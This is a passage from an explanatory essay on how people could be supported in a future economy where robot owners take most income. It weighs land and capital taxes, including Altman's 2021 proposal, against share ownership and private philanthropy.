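If output doubled every two years, it would grow tenfold in under seven years and a hundredfold in about 13. But $10,000 might buy less by then. Robots would make clothes and phones cheaper, while competition for land could make rent and food more expensive, so a payment fixed in dollars might not keep people housed. Recipients would be safer with a guaranteed amount of land, food and electricity.

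If the owners want very little, their economy might be much smaller than today's, and supporting everyone could take most of its capacity. But they would have idle machines or could build more, and they would give up hardly anything because they wouldn't want the extra output for themselves.

Governments would have to find new things to tax. A *Free Exchange* column notes that the average country in the OECD raises about half of its tax revenue from labour and another 30% from consumption. Without wages, most of the revenue from labour and much of the revenue from consumption would vanish. In 2021, Sam Altman proposed taxing capital and land instead. Each year, large American companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The proceeds would go to every adult, and he estimated that each could receive about $13,500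 a year within a decade.

Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, and if they bid up its price, the tax brings in more just when people need it most. In the formula with a land exponent of 0.1, land rent is always a tenth of output. If output were ten times today's, a tax that took all of that rent would raise about $14,000 a year for each person in the world.

The tax on companies would gradually spread ownership. If people kept every share they received and companies issued no other new shares, the public would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and half after 28. Share values rise with the machine economy, but wages may not. If the total value of companies grew a hundredfold, $10,000 in a fund that owned a fixed percentage of every company would grow to $1 million.

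But even if many people owned capital at first, ownership could become concentrated. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an essay by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who expect the share of income going to the owners of robots to approach 100%. Inequality would then grow without limit, because those who reinvested the most and chose the best investments would own more and more. A family that had to sell shares to pay the rent would fall behind for good. Taxes on capital could prevent this, but Mowshowitz points out that they depend on a working government that can make the owners pay.

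They also usually assume a national government. Altman's fund, for example, would pay Americans. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel asks how countries outside the AI supply chain could get some of the gains. Their governments could buy shares while these were still affordable, or charge for minerals and land that the owners wanted. A poor country with no minerals, few savings and nothing else to sell would depend on foreigners' generosity.

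### Why support might not come

Private generosity could in principle be enough. With output 100 times today's, each of 10,000 equal owners would have an income of about $1.15 trillion. Eight of them could pay everyone $1,100 a year by giving away all their income, or 77 could by each giving a tenth. Kling's reader would need fewer than 1% of the robot lords to be benevolent. The others would still have to leave enough land and energy for the recipients to buy, which is harder to count on if some of them are insatiable.

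The habits of today's rich are mixed evidence of how much the owners would give. In recent years, *Forbes* magazine has found that most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5% of their wealth over their lifetimes. It counts only money that has reached charities doing the work, not money still in a donor's foundation. A few rich donors, such as MacKenzie Scott, have given away many billions very quickly. Giving 5% over 50 years comes to about 0.1% of wealth a year. If the owners' wealth were three times world output and they gave at that rate, everyone else would receive about $43 each a year at today's level of output, and about $4,300 if output were 100 times as large. So owners who gave this little could still keep the whole world out of extreme poverty, if they grew rich enough and divided their gifts equally.

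The last condition is the least likely. Donors choose whom to help, and much of what rich Americans give now goes to universities, hospitals and museums in their own country. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If each is a dollar a day short of that, the gap is about $300 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of world output. Delivering the money to the right people would add to the bill, but governments and billionaires could afford it many times over. They haven't paid it even though the sacrifice would be small, so making the sacrifice smaller by becoming 100 times richer may not change that.

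*ACHIEVING ABEL* (Brothers Judd Blog, 2026) excerpts an essay by Andy Hall, who doubts that the AI companies' own plans for redistribution can work. He writes that people extract social contracts from the powerful rather than receive them as gifts. He expects voters shut out of a booming economy to be so angry that they may prevent the boom. The blog is more optimistic, commenting that wealth will become ever easier to create and that the many will decide how to distribute it. Both views assume that the many will still have the power to decide.

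If they might lose that power, the form of support matters as well as the amount. A monthly allowance continues only as long as the owner who pays it, and later his heirs, choose to keep paying. A family that already owns its house, a field and some shares in the machines needs only the courts and police to keep recognising its property rights, as they now do for the owners.
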